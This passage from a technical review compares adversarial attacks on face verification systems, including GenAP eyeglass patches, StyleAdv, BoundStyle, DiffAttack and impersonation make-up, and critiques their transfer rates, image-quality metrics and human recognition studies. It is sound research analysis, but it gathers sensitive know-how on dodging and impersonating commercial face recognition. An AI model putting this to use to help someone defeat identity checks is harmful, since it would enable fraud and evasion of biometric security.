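Two problems make the size of the advantage uncertain. The paper gives the pixel limit for dodging as 40 steps in the main text but 255 in the appendix, which amounts to no limit. If the appendix is right, the pixel patches may have overfitted more than they needed to. GenAP also starts with a random generated face, so the attacker's photograph has part of a stranger's face around the eyes before the search begins. This alone might cause some rejections, and those rejections would transfer. A fair control would use patches from random codes without any search, but Xiao and colleagues report no such test for dodging.

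#### Impersonation

As a control for impersonation, Xiao and colleagues cut the eyeglass region out of the target person's photograph and pasted it onto the attacker's, without any search. The pixel column now shows the best of three methods, again on CelebA-HQ.

| Surrogate → target | Pasted from target's photograph | Pixel patch | GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → CosFace | 37.00% | 49.75% | 58.25% |
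| ArcFace → FaceNet | 30.00% | 34.25% | 46.25% |
| CosFace → ArcFace | 47.25% | 52.50% | 65.75% |
| CosFace → FaceNet | 30.00% | 41.75% | 52.50% |
| FaceNet → ArcFace | 47.25% | 30.00% | 27.50% |
| FaceNet → CosFace | 37.00% | 33.00% | 24.50% |

With ArcFace or CosFace as the surrogate, GenAP beat the best pixel patch by 8.5 to 13.25 points in impersonation. These gains are smaller than those for dodging but easier to interpret, because a random stranger's eyes would rarely make the attacker match one particular person, and GenAP also beat the target's real eyes by 16 to 22.5 points.

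FaceNet was the exception among the surrogates. With it, GenAP did worse than the best pixel patch on CelebA-HQ, and both did worse than simple pasting. On LFW, GenAP beat the pixel patch against ArcFace (24.5% to 16.5%) and matched it against CosFace, but pasting still did better than both. The exception was clearer when the patch was shaped like a respirator instead of glasses. On CelebA-HQ, the best pixel patch of that shape transferred from FaceNet to ArcFace 37% of the time, compared with 19.5% for GenAP.

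The cause of this exception is unclear. GenAP fooled FaceNet itself less often than the pixel patch did (90.25% against 97.75%), which may be part of the cause. But a variant that randomly resized and padded the image during the search fooled FaceNet 96.5% of the time, and its images transferred even less well. The exception appears only when FaceNet is the surrogate, since images made on the other two verifiers transferred well to FaceNet. Face-like changes therefore transfer better from some surrogates than from others, and an attacker who picked FaceNet would have gained little from the generator.

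### Generator weights

GenAP might transfer well because its patches look like faces, or merely because any generator limits the search to smooth, structured images. To separate these explanations, Xiao and colleagues repeated the impersonation test using the same StyleGAN2 network with three different sets of weights. They used ArcFace as the surrogate and photographs from CelebA-HQ.

| Generator weights | ArcFace (white-box) | CosFace | FaceNet |
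|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.25% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Trained on cars | 98.50% | 9.50% | 10.75% |
| Trained on faces | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% |

The car generator gives the best evidence that patches transfer because they look like faces. It has the same network architecture and number of adjustable values as the face generator, and its patches fooled ArcFace almost as often. Yet they rarely transferred, doing far worse than pixel patches. Transfer therefore depends heavily on what the generator has learned to draw, not only on its structure.

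Attacks that use a face generator can still transfer poorly. In a smaller comparison on 100 CelebA pairs, Xiao and colleagues confined an older attack, SemanticAdv, to the eyeglass region. SemanticAdv blends a photograph with a version in which one attribute, such as hair colour, has changed. It fooled ArcFace, the surrogate, on 82% of pairs, but CosFace on only 19% and FaceNet on 11%. GenAP fooled the same three models on 100%, 51% and 36% of pairs, respectively. SemanticAdv's changes were too slight to work well in this setting, even against the surrogate.

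### The choice of latent space

Xiao and colleagues also varied which part of StyleGAN2 the search could adjust. They again tested impersonation on CelebA-HQ, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

| What the search adjusts | ArcFace (white-box) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 41.75% | 11.25% | 8.00% |
| W | 95.75% | 47.75% | 38.25% |
| W+ | 100% | 57.50% | 46.25% |
| Noise grids | 20.75% | 5.00% | 4.50% |
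| W+ and noise grids | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% |

The noise grids gave the weakest attack even though they hold millions of adjustable values, and adding them to W+ made almost no difference. The number of adjustable values therefore does not explain these results. The verifier results also fit the earlier observation, made by eye, that new noise leaves a face's identity unchanged.

Z and W both have 512 numbers, but the search succeeded more than twice as often in W. Part of the gap may come from the optimiser settings. Xiao and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, which usually moves each number by about 0.01 per step. In 100 steps, a number can therefore move by about 1, which is only one standard deviation in Z. A longer search or larger steps might have improved the result for Z.

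Xiao and colleagues also found that ProGAN, an older face generator with a single latent space similar to Z, fooled ArcFace on 67.5% of pairs. They suggest that StyleGAN's layer-by-layer image generation may be important for the attack. But in the same table, StyleGAN2 did worse than ProGAN when the search used Z, so StyleGAN's advantage seems to come from access to W or W+ and not from the synthesis network alone.

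The extra freedom of W+ did not cause overfitting, although a larger pixel limit did. On CelebA-HQ, transfer to CosFace was 50% of the white-box rate in W and 57.5% in W+. On LFW, W and W+ were almost equal against FaceNet, at 39% and 38.25%.

W+ is therefore a good choice for filling a small region with no limit on the change. GenAP's ranking of the spaces may not hold for attacks on a whole face, because these must also preserve the person's appearance, and codes far from W are harder to edit well.

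### StyleAdv and its queries to the target

GenAP and StyleAdv both compute their gradients on a surrogate. GenAP uses no output from the target verifier, while StyleAdv can query the target one to three times and stops once the target rejects the pair.

This makes StyleAdv's success rates hard to compare with those of a pure transfer test. Suppose an edit crosses the surrogate's threshold after 40 steps and the target's threshold after 70. An attacker without queries might stop at 40 and fail. With StyleAdv, a query would show that the edit needed more steps. Its success rate therefore depends partly on how far the step limit lets a face change.

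Le and Carlsson report very high dodging success against all five verifiers. The table gives LFW results for the ordinary version, which edits the latent code, and the residual version, which changes the detail that inversion lost.

| Target verifier | Latent version | Residual version, as published | Residual version, same-person pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (IRSE50) | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
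| ArcFace (IR152) | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| FaceNet | 96.5% | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| CurricularFace | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| MobileFaceNet | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The last column corrects the published dodging rate by counting only same-person pairs. The published 95.3% is the share of all 6,000 LFW test pairs that FaceNet rejected after the attack, including 3,000 different-person pairs that it should reject. An appendix shows that it rejected all 3,000 of those and 2,718 of the 3,000 same-person pairs, which gives a dodging rate of 90.6%.

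Le and Carlsson give no such counts for the latent version. If its rates contain the same error, the lowest would fall from 94.3% to 88.5%. On a second dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, the published rates were 93.2% to 96.1% for the latent version and 94.9% to 98.3% for the residual version.

#### Dodging compared with impersonation

In a separate test, Le and Carlsson edited faces towards a target person, using gradients from ArcFace (IRSE50). The edited faces no longer matched the original person in 84% of cases for FaceNet, 95% for MobileFaceNet, 98% for CurricularFace and 100% for the other ArcFace model. Far fewer matched the target person, which Le and Carlsson call an inherent limitation of the method.

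They also counted how often the edited face ended up closer to the target than to the original person, which happened in many cases. This is a much weaker result than impersonation. With a distance threshold of 1.1, a face at distance 1.4 from the original and 1.3 from the target is closer to the target, but the verifier matches it to neither.

Le and Carlsson's results suggest that the best edit for dodging is often a poor one for impersonation. When they used an editing tool called StyleFlow, changes to the beard and baldness moved faces furthest from the original person, by more than 1.0 on average, but left them far from the target. Changes to age and head angle brought faces closest to the target. There were exceptions, such as purple hair made with another tool, which did well by both measures. These results are average distances, not success rates.

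#### Transfer between pairs of verifiers

Le and Carlsson also made images using each of the five verifiers and measured the dodging distance on all five. They divided each distance by the verifier's threshold, so a value above 1 means the average distance is large enough for the verifier to reject the match. The averages below come from their rounded results.

| StyleAdv version | Same verifier | Different verifier |
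|---|---|---|
| Latent | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| Residual | 1.50 | 1.23 |

On average, the residual and latent versions perform almost equally on a different verifier, which does not support Le and Carlsson's conclusion that the residual version transfers better. When the verifier changes, the residual version loses more than half of its margin above the threshold, while the latent version loses none. One would expect this if face-like edits transfer better than added detail.

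Oddly, latent edits worked slightly better on verifiers that supplied no gradients. This could be because the search stopped once the target rejected the pair, which would put every average a little above 1, whichever verifier supplied the gradients. The paper does not make clear whether these tests used queries, so the results are only weak evidence about transfer.

### Adv-Attribute

*Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner test of impersonation with whole faces. Its attack uses StyleGAN to edit five attributes: smiling, eyeglasses, moustache, blurriness and pale skin. A small network for each attribute adds adversarial noise to the edit. At every step, the attack updates the network for whichever attribute brings the face closest to the target.

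Jia and colleagues used two verifiers to make each adversarial image, then tested it on a third without querying the third beforehand. They paired 100 attackers with 10 targets and set the thresholds to give a 1% false acceptance rate. The table shows impersonation success rates on portraits from FFHQ, the Flickr collection used to train StyleGAN.

| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
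| PGD | 19.3% | 21.8% | 2.6% |
| GenAP | 12.0% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3% | 49.9% | 31.9% |

The results on CelebA-HQ were similar. Adv-Attribute did much better than the other two attacks, but GenAP beat PGD only against FaceNet. PGD could change the whole face here, while GenAP could change only the eyeglass region, so this is consistent with the earlier GenAP results.

The perturbation limit, ε, may also have weakened PGD. Jia and colleagues set it to 0.3, or about 77 steps out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. The pixel patches in the GenAP study transferred best with a limit of about 40 steps. PGD may have overfitted to its surrogate models at the higher limit, so a better choice of ε could narrow the gap between PGD and Adv-Attribute.

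### Transfer scores for BoundStyle and DiffPrivate

The most systematic comparison of how dodging attacks transfer between verifiers is from 2026. For each of seven verifiers, Shapira and colleagues took the images that BoundStyle and DiffPrivate had made with full access to that verifier and tested them on the other six. Both attacks used their largest edit budgets.

Let $S_{ii}$ be the share of pairs that verifier $i$ rejects when the attack uses its own gradients, and $S_{ij}$ the share that verifier $j$ rejects when it sees the same images. The transfer score is

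$$T_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{S_{ij}}{S_{ii}}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i,$$

where $N$ is 7. For example, if a surrogate rejects 60% of the altered pairs and two other verifiers reject 45% and 39%, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.65 and the surrogate's score is 0.70. A score of 1 means that the attack works as well on other verifiers as on the surrogate.

| Attack | LFW | VGG-Face |
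|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| DiffPrivate | 0.43 | 0.68 |

BoundStyle's images transferred better than DiffPrivate's on both datasets. DiffPrivate reduced the LFW accuracy of SwinT, the only vision transformer, to 49% when it used SwinT's own gradients, but the images it made with the convolutional networks left SwinT's accuracy at 90% to 97%.

The transfer score is relative to the white-box success rate, so a method with a higher score can still have fewer successful attacks on other verifiers. Multiplying each score by the average white-box rate gives a rough estimate of success on those verifiers. On LFW, the estimate is about 41% for BoundStyle and 28% for DiffPrivate. On VGG-Face, it is about 54% for BoundStyle and 57% for DiffPrivate, which loses more in transfer but starts from a higher white-box rate.

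Both attacks probably score higher on VGG-Face because more of its pairs start near the threshold, where almost any change could make several verifiers reject them. Inversion error has a similar effect, since every verifier rates a poor reconstruction as less similar to the person.

#### The effect of stopping early

DiffPrivate normally stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, so its images may lie just past the surrogate's threshold, with little margin for a verifier that responds less strongly. BoundStyle can keep increasing the distance after crossing the threshold.

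Shapira and colleagues turned early stopping off and ran DiffPrivate on LFW for 20 to 70 steps. Its score ranged from 0.53 to 0.61 and was highest at 70 steps. More steps therefore did not cause overfitting, and they conclude that the gap reflects inherent differences between the attacks.

In the same results, the stopping rule seems to account for part of the gap. DiffPrivate scored 0.43 with early stopping and 0.61 after 70 steps without it, while BoundStyle scored 0.76. If the scores are comparable, which Shapira and colleagues caution against assuming, more than half of the original gap disappears without early stopping. The rest may arise because DiffPrivate relies partly on fine noise that affects one verifier more than another.

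#### How different the seven verifiers are

These scores may overstate how well the attacks would transfer to an unrelated verifier, because the seven verifiers overlap in design and training and may share weaknesses that other verifiers lack.

BoundStyle's largest budget also allows edits that change the face a lot. If an edit makes someone look like a different person, every accurate verifier should reject the pair. The attack would then transfer very well without exposing any error, so a high transfer score is evidence of a shared weakness only when people still recognise the face.

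### DiffAttack

*DiffAttack* (2026) reports some of the highest impersonation rates. It uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trains small add-on layers for the denoising model instead of searching for a latent code. It trains new layers for 45 steps on each pair of faces.

The attack minimises a weighted sum of three terms, each averaged over several surrogates. The identity term for one surrogate is

$$\max\big(0,\; \tau - \cos(f(x_{\text{adv}}), f(x_t))\big),$$

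where $\tau$ is the surrogate's match threshold and $x_t$ the target person's photograph. With a threshold of 0.4, an image with similarity 0.25 to the target adds 0.15, and one with similarity 0.45 adds nothing. On its own, this term would stop pushing once the surrogate accepted the image.

The directional term continues to push the embedding towards the target. It compares the direction in which the embedding has moved with the direction from the original person's embedding to the target's, and it is zero when the two are the same. The last term penalises any similarity to the original person's embedding above a small margin.

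Since none of the terms rewards resemblance to the original photograph, the image stays close to it only because the process starts from the photograph's code, with a fixed amount of noise added, and because training is short.

The experiment used 1,000 portraits from each of two datasets, paired with five target people per dataset. The thresholds allowed a 1% false acceptance rate. The right-hand columns show how often the unaltered portraits already matched the target.

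| Verifier | DiffAttack, FFHQ | DiffAttack, CelebA-HQ | Unaltered, FFHQ | Unaltered, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 87.72% | 89.50% | 3.20% | 2.10% |
| IRSE50 | 93.45% | 93.65% | 2.20% | 5.61% |
| MobileFace | 94.24% | 95.03% | 4.90% | 13.60% |
| FaceNet | 62.63% | 62.63% | 2.10% | 0.80% |

The paper presents the average of the eight results, 84.86%, as a black-box rate. Whether it is one depends on which verifiers served as surrogates, and the paper gives two conflicting descriptions. In one passage, the attack leaves out the verifier being tested. In others, it always uses IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace. If the second description is right, six of the eight results come from verifiers whose gradients the attack used, and only the FaceNet results measure transfer.

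The FaceNet rate of 62.63% is still far above the rate for unaltered portraits, but DiffAIM, a make-up attack based on a diffusion model, did better in the paper's own comparison, reaching 68.21% on FFHQ and 64.14% on CelebA-HQ. It is puzzling that the FaceNet rates are identical on the two datasets, and a single test on 1,000 portraits cannot give exactly 62.63%. The figures may be averages over several runs or come from a different number of pairs.

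#### Image quality

The paper compares the images from six attacks by SSIM, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the overall statistics of a set of altered images with those of real ones. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for SSIM and PSNR.

| Attack, from highest to lowest SSIM | SSIM | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 0.96 | 24.5 | 27.6 |
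| TIP-IM (pixel noise) | 0.92 | 33.2 | 38.7 |
| Adv-CPG | 0.90 | 30.0 | 26.1 |
| DiffAM | 0.89 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 0.81 | 28.9 | 22.6 |
| DiffAIM | 0.74 | 25.4 | 23.2 |

DiffAttack had the best SSIM but the second-worst FID and PSNR. Its PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 15 steps out of 255, compared with about 6 for TIP-IM. High SSIM with low PSNR could mean that DiffAttack mostly makes broad changes in brightness or colour, which affect SSIM less than changes in fine structure. The scores do not support the paper's claim that the images are indistinguishable from genuine photographs, and none of the three metrics tests whether the face still shows the original person.

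### Tests on commercial services

A commercial face-comparison service is a stricter test of transfer because researchers usually don't know its network or training data. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues submitted their altered images to Face++ and to Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud platform. Each service compared two digital images and returned a similarity score. The table shows the results for CelebA-HQ images made using ArcFace.

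| Service and goal | Pasted from target's photograph | Pixel patch | GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++, dodging | Not reported | 16.25% | 79.75% |
| Aliyun, dodging | Not reported | 73.50% | 99.00% |
| Face++, impersonation | 24.25% | 25.25% | 34.25% |
| Aliyun, impersonation | 9.00% | 7.50% | 17.00% |

GenAP did better than pixel patches for both goals, but the FaceNet exception extended to Face++, a commercial service. There, GenAP images made on FaceNet had an impersonation success rate of 12.5%, compared with 17.25% for the pixel patch and 24.25% for simple pasting.

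The difference between the services may come from their thresholds. A strict threshold makes dodging easy and impersonation hard, which is the pattern for Aliyun. Xiao and colleagues explain how they set the thresholds for their own three verifiers, but they do not report which scores counted as a match on the services or how often the services rejected unaltered same-person pairs. The dodging rates are also hard to interpret because part of a random face around the eyes might be enough to cause a rejection.

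These findings apply to two services as they were in 2021. Providers can replace a network or change a threshold without notice, so the rates are weak evidence of how the same services perform today.

The 2026 results for Face++ are much more limited, as *DiffAttack* gives the service's confidence scores for only a few example images. DiffAttack's examples scored 76.6 and 76.1, compared with 78.4 for the older Adv-Diffusion attack and 75.7 for the pixel attack TIP-IM. The paper gives no success rate over a set of pairs and no threshold for these scores. The scores show some similarity to the target person, but not whether the service would have accepted the match.

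#### Camera capture and liveness

Tests that compare two uploaded image files leave out much of a real identity check. At a border gate or on a locked phone, a camera takes the picture instead, which adds changes in pose, lighting, focus and compression. Many systems also have a liveness check, which tries to confirm that the camera sees a live person and not a printed photograph or a screen. BoundStyle's results have the same limitation, since Shapira and colleagues assume that the attacker submits a digital image.

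Xiao and colleagues ran one small physical test in which a volunteer wore printed eyeglass frames designed to impersonate three different people. They took 100 video frames for each target and compared GenAP with pixel patches on two verifiers whose gradients had not been used to make the attacks. GenAP gave the higher average similarity in five of six cases, for example 0.27 against 0.17 for one target on CosFace. The advantage seems to persist after printing and filming, but the researchers tested only one wearer and reported similarities instead of successful matches.

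*ImU*, by An, Yao and colleagues, addresses changes in pose more directly. The attack uses StyleGAN to design make-up for impersonation. It inverts several photographs of the attacker into W+ and searches for one edit that works for all of them, because the attacker has to wear the same make-up in every pose.

An and colleagues evaluated the attack on ten pretrained models and two commercial services. They report that its black-box success rate was 16 times that of existing methods, and that attackers wearing the make-up could also fool online services. In one example, a cosmetology student applied the make-up to the attacker, and the recognition network identified the attacker as the target in every photograph shown. That network was a classifier that had to choose from a fixed list of at least 2,600 people. A verifier can reject everyone, so this result does not show that a verifier would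 have accepted the attacker as the target.

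## Whether people still see the same person

When an edit makes a verifier reject a pair of images, the rejection is an error only if people still see the same person in both. An edited image can closely resemble the original photograph and still look like someone else. For example, if an attack slightly narrows the jaw and leaves the hair, clothes and background alone, someone who compares the result with a photograph from another year may see a stranger. Conversely, converting a colour portrait to black and white changes nearly every pixel, yet the person usually remains easy to recognise.

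Researchers need to measure both how closely the altered image resembles its original and whether people can match it to another photograph of the same face. Matching is the task a face verifier performs. Image similarity scores, such as HRFA's SSIM of 0.757, measure only resemblance to the original.

### What similarity scores measure

SSIM works directly from pixel values. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which StyleAdv uses in its loss, works from the activations of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

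$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_p \big\| c_l \odot \big(a_{l,p}(x) - a_{l,p}(x_0)\big) \big\|_2^2.$$

Here $a_{l,p}(x)$ is the list of activations at position $p$ in layer $l$, scaled to length 1. The weights $c_l$ set how much each activation counts, and $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer. Identical images have a distance of 0.

The weights come from human judgements. People saw a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and took about three seconds to choose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, small shifts, compression and the artefacts of image-processing networks.

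On average, SSIM matched 63.1% of these choices, and three standard networks matched between 67.0% and 68.9% before Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights. Random guessing would match 50%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly 36% to 54% of the gap between SSIM and people.

None of these choices concerned identity. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly so that the meaning of the picture wouldn't affect people's judgements. In a portrait 1024 pixels wide, a 64-pixel patch might show part of an eye but not the distance between the eyes. LPIPS measures resemblance better than SSIM does, but a low LPIPS distance doesn't show that people would still recognise the person.

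### StyleAdv's image quality

Le and Carlsson compared StyleAdv's images with those of two older tools: Fawkes, which adds pixel changes to photographs, and SemanticAdv, which edits facial attributes. They measured LPIPS, mean squared pixel error and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales.

| Attack | LPIPS | MS-SSIM, as published | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
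| StyleAdv, residual version | 0.186 | 0.137 | 0.031 |
| StyleAdv, latent version | 0.267 | 0.228 | 0.055 |
| Fawkes | 0.468 | 0.626 | 0.446 |
| SemanticAdv | 0.533 | 0.789 | 0.475 |

Identical images normally have an MS-SSIM score of 1, so higher is better, and the 0.137 in Le and Carlsson's table would be very poor. They write that lower is better for all three measures, although the arrows in the table point up. They may have subtracted the usual score from 1. In that case, the usual scores for the four attacks would be about 0.86, 0.77, 0.37 and 0.21, which would fit the ranking by the other two measures. But they do not mention a subtraction, so these values are unsafe to compare with SSIM scores from other studies.

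The comparison with the older tools also looks doubtful. Fawkes is meant to make changes that people can barely see, but its mean squared error of 0.446 means a typical pixel error of about 170 out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, or 85 if they run from −1 to 1. A difference in cropping between the original and altered images could cause errors this large, and it would worsen the other scores too. StyleAdv has an advantage on LPIPS because its search minimises that distance directly.

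Le and Carlsson's examples suggest that these scores can fail to reflect a change of identity. They put unguided edits and guided edits, which move a face towards a chosen attribute, in the same row because their scores were statistically similar. Yet they report that some unguided edits caused a "noticeable shift in identity resemblance", while guided edits preserved the visual resemblance. They based this on a few example images and did not test whether people could match the edited faces to other photographs.

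StyleAdv is meant to defeat automated systems, and Le and Carlsson accept that people may still recognise some of the edited faces. This can be an advantage for a privacy tool, since friends should still know who is in the picture.

### A recognition test with 181 people

Shapira and colleagues tested recognition directly in a user study with 181 participants. Each participant labeled 30 pairs of images "same" or "different". Ten pairs showed two different people. The other 20 showed the same person, with one unaltered image and one that was either unaltered or edited by BoundStyle or DiffPrivate. The researchers drew the images at random from LFW and VGG-Face combined.

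Participants were right about 85% of the time on unaltered pairs. The table gives their accuracy on edited pairs.

| Attack and edit length | Correct answers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8% | 59.5–70.1% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3% | 51.5–63.1% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2% | 41.8–54.6% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2% | 27.5–39.3% |
| DiffPrivate, 2 | 69.8% | 64.2–75.5% |
| DiffPrivate, 3 | 67.2% | 60.9–73.1% |
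| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% | 49.0–60.8% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 54.5% | 48.7–60.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% | 41.1–53.0% |

The right answer for an edited pair was always "same", but at BoundStyle's largest budget, participants said the images showed different people two thirds of the time. Even the smallest budget lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Inversion error may account for some of that drop, but the study did not include unedited reconstructions as a control to measure its effect.

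Shapira and colleagues cite the study as their reason for capping edits at 3 and 6, since longer edits would change people's identities too much. By that standard, a BoundStyle budget of 3 already looks too high. They acknowledge the steep drop and describe the largest budgets as stress tests rather than realistic attacks.

The ranges may be slightly too narrow. Their widths match those expected from roughly 230 to 310 independent answers per setting, but each participant gave many answers. Someone who says "different" whenever they are unsure will do so repeatedly, so their answers are not independent.

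### Comparing people with verifiers

Shapira and colleagues report the user study and the verifiers' results separately and do not compare them. The table below does so, using only their figures. It shows the share of BoundStyle's same-person pairs that people and the seven verifiers accepted.

| Edit budget β | People, both datasets | Verifiers, LFW | Verifiers, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
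| 1.5 | 57.3% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 45.8% | 37.1% |

The verifiers did no worse than people at any budget, and usually did much better. The gap was smallest at the largest budget on VGG-Face, where the verifiers' average fell inside the 95% range for people.

This is surprising because BoundStyle searches for changes that mislead a verifier, without considering human observers. If it mainly exploited weaknesses that only verifiers have, people should have done better than the verifiers. Much of its effect probably comes from making the person look different to anyone.

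However, people also did worse than the verifiers on unaltered pairs, getting about 85% right compared with 99%. Dividing each result by the corresponding accuracy on unaltered pairs adjusts for this difference.

| Edit budget β | People, share of clean accuracy | Verifiers, LFW | Verifiers, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 94% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 87% | 73% |
| 2 | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 39% | 46% | 37% |

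The verifiers still come out ahead on LFW, but their lead on VGG-Face is small and disappears at the largest budget.

By contrast, DiffPrivate's edits affected the verifiers more than they affected people. At the largest edit length, people accepted 47% of the pairs, while the verifiers accepted about 35.5% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face. People kept 55% of their clean accuracy, and the verifiers kept 36% and 16% of theirs. People also did better than the verifiers on both datasets at an edit length of 5. This fits the earlier evidence that DiffPrivate relies partly on noise that people do not notice.

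The participants in the comparison were chosen because they were easy to recruit, so they may not represent the general public, let alone trained border officers. Some may also have recognised the public figures in the photographs, which would make matching easier.

The datasets do not match exactly either, because the study pooled LFW and VGG-Face. If the pool had the same mix as the 216 and 156 test pairs, the verifiers' combined averages for BoundStyle would be about 88%, 80%, 68% and 42%, all still above the figures for people.

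The most serious problem is that people and verifiers used different standards. Shapira and colleagues set each verifier's threshold to accept 1% of different-person pairs, while participants decided for themselves how much similarity was enough. A cautious participant would reject more edited faces than a verifier even if both could tell faces apart equally well. With a stricter threshold, the verifiers would accept fewer edited faces, and might no longer accept more than the participants did.

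### When an edit makes a different face

A dodging image that people also reject is a different face, not an adversarial example.

Average accuracies do not show how often each outcome occurred. At BoundStyle's largest budget, the verifiers rejected about 54% of the LFW pairs, and people accepted 33% of the pairs in their mixed set. If the two sets were comparable, the verifiers could have rejected all, some or none of the pairs that people accepted, so the share of true adversarial examples could be anywhere from 0 to 33%.

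The averages are more informative for DiffPrivate. At the largest edit length, people accepted 47% of pairs, while the verifiers would have accepted about 27% of a pool with the same mix of datasets. If the participants saw a representative sample of the altered images, then in at least 20% of cases people accepted a pair that a verifier rejected.

Kindermans and Staats avoided this uncertainty in their experiment with drawn curves by using software to recompute the correct answer after every latent edit. Without this step, they would have counted many correct responses as errors, because larger edits changed the correct answer more often.

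They also measured how far each image was from the point where the correct answer changes. Of the ordinary images, 6% were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of the images that the classifier got wrong without an attack. Images misclassified because of latent edits also tended to be closer to that point than ordinary images, and many of these curves looked ambiguous to people. For a verifier, the equivalent would be a pair of faces that people disagree about. Rejecting such a pair is a much less serious error than rejecting one that nearly everybody accepts.

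No formula can determine whether two face images show the same person, so researchers often assume that an edited face keeps its original label. *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (2021) describes the risk of this assumption in test sets made from generated faces. If an edit is so strong that the face no longer looks like the same person, the verifier's correct rejection is counted as an error. The researchers examined the pairs with the worst false rejections. Edits to lighting and expression seemed to preserve identity, but some pose changes altered facial details enough that the label might have been wrong. The researchers call the preservation of identity "a subjective question".

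Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used human judgements in place of the assumed labels. They generated 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces, varying pose, lighting, age and expression, to test verifiers for racial and gender bias. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five.

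Suppose a pair receives the ratings 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 0 means "likely same" and 1 means "likely different". The middle five ratings average 0.25. Liang and colleagues treated a pair as showing the same person if that average was 0.3 or less, so this pair would count as a match despite two ratings on the "different" side.

Most ratings agreed with the identity the researchers intended, but a substantial minority did not, even though these were ordinary edits, not attacks. Ratings of the same pair also varied, with a median standard deviation of about 0.3. Liang and colleagues consider this good consistency, but 0.3 is slightly more than one step on the scale. They also warn that people may have relied on clues such as nearly identical hairstyles.

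The same procedure would work for latent attacks. Rating all 372 of BoundStyle's test pairs at four budgets would take about 13,400 judgements per verifier, far fewer than the 432,000 that Liang and colleagues collected for their pairs. Researchers could then count an attack as successful only when the verifier rejected a pair that people had judged a match.

### Type I attacks

An attacker can also search for the opposite error, changing a face so much that people see somebody else while the verifier still accepts the match. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) call this a Type I attack, after the statistical term for a false positive, and the usual adversarial attack Type II, after the term for a false negative. The table applies their distinction to an original photograph and its edited copy.

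| Result of the edit | Verifier's answer | People's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Successful dodging (Type II) | Different people | Same person |
| Successful Type I attack | Same person | Different people |
| A different face, correctly rejected | Different people | Different people |

Type I attacks and impersonation both end in a false acceptance, but in a Type I attack, the attacker starts with a photograph that already matches and changes the face until it no longer looks like that person.

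Tang and colleagues argue that the two types of attack exploit different faults. A model is vulnerable to Type II attacks if it relies on a feature that people ignore, such as faint noise, because an attacker can change that feature without anyone noticing. It is vulnerable to Type I attacks if it ignores a feature that people use. A model can therefore be robust to one type but not the other. For example, a verifier that accepted every pair would resist all dodging attacks but accept every impostor.

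They demonstrated the second fault with points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space of 100 dimensions. Their network learned to tell the spheres apart with an error rate below 1 in 10,000, although its design let it use only 90 directions. They could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output by changing the point only in the ten directions the network did not use. Testing had not revealed the fault because ordinary points rarely differed in those ten directions alone.

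One attack on FaceNet searched the latent codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs it. The search changed a face's apparent gender while penalising changes to its FaceNet embedding. The penalty started at zero, so the face could change freely at first, then increased to bring the embedding back towards the original.

Tang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 CelebA images, using FaceNet's threshold of 1.242. They counted an attack as successful when FaceNet still matched the two images and human judges agreed that the result showed a different person of the other gender. With thirty judges, the average success rate was 69.8%.

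This is good evidence that FaceNet can accept two faces that people see as different. However, in every success the face's apparent gender also changed, so the test does not show how often FaceNet would miss a change of identity alone. The images were also only 64 × 64 pixels. A stronger test would be to ask people whether the edited face matched another photograph of the original person, as Shapira and colleagues did for dodging.

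Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to the generator itself in *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (2020). They changed StyleGAN's intermediate code as much as possible while keeping the decoded picture almost the same. The average FaceNet distance between the original and new faces was 0.332, far below their threshold of 1.2. The average similarity under InsightFace, another face recogniser, was 0.923, well above its threshold of 0.6.

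A large latent edit can therefore leave a face almost unchanged, while BoundStyle's much more selective search can make a face hard to recognise within a fixed budget. However, it is unclear how much Sun and colleagues changed the codes. They describe deviations above 150% in their examples but report an average of 0.188 in their results table. Their measure also divides each change by the original number, so a small change to a number near zero can produce a very large deviation.

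## Experiments with defences

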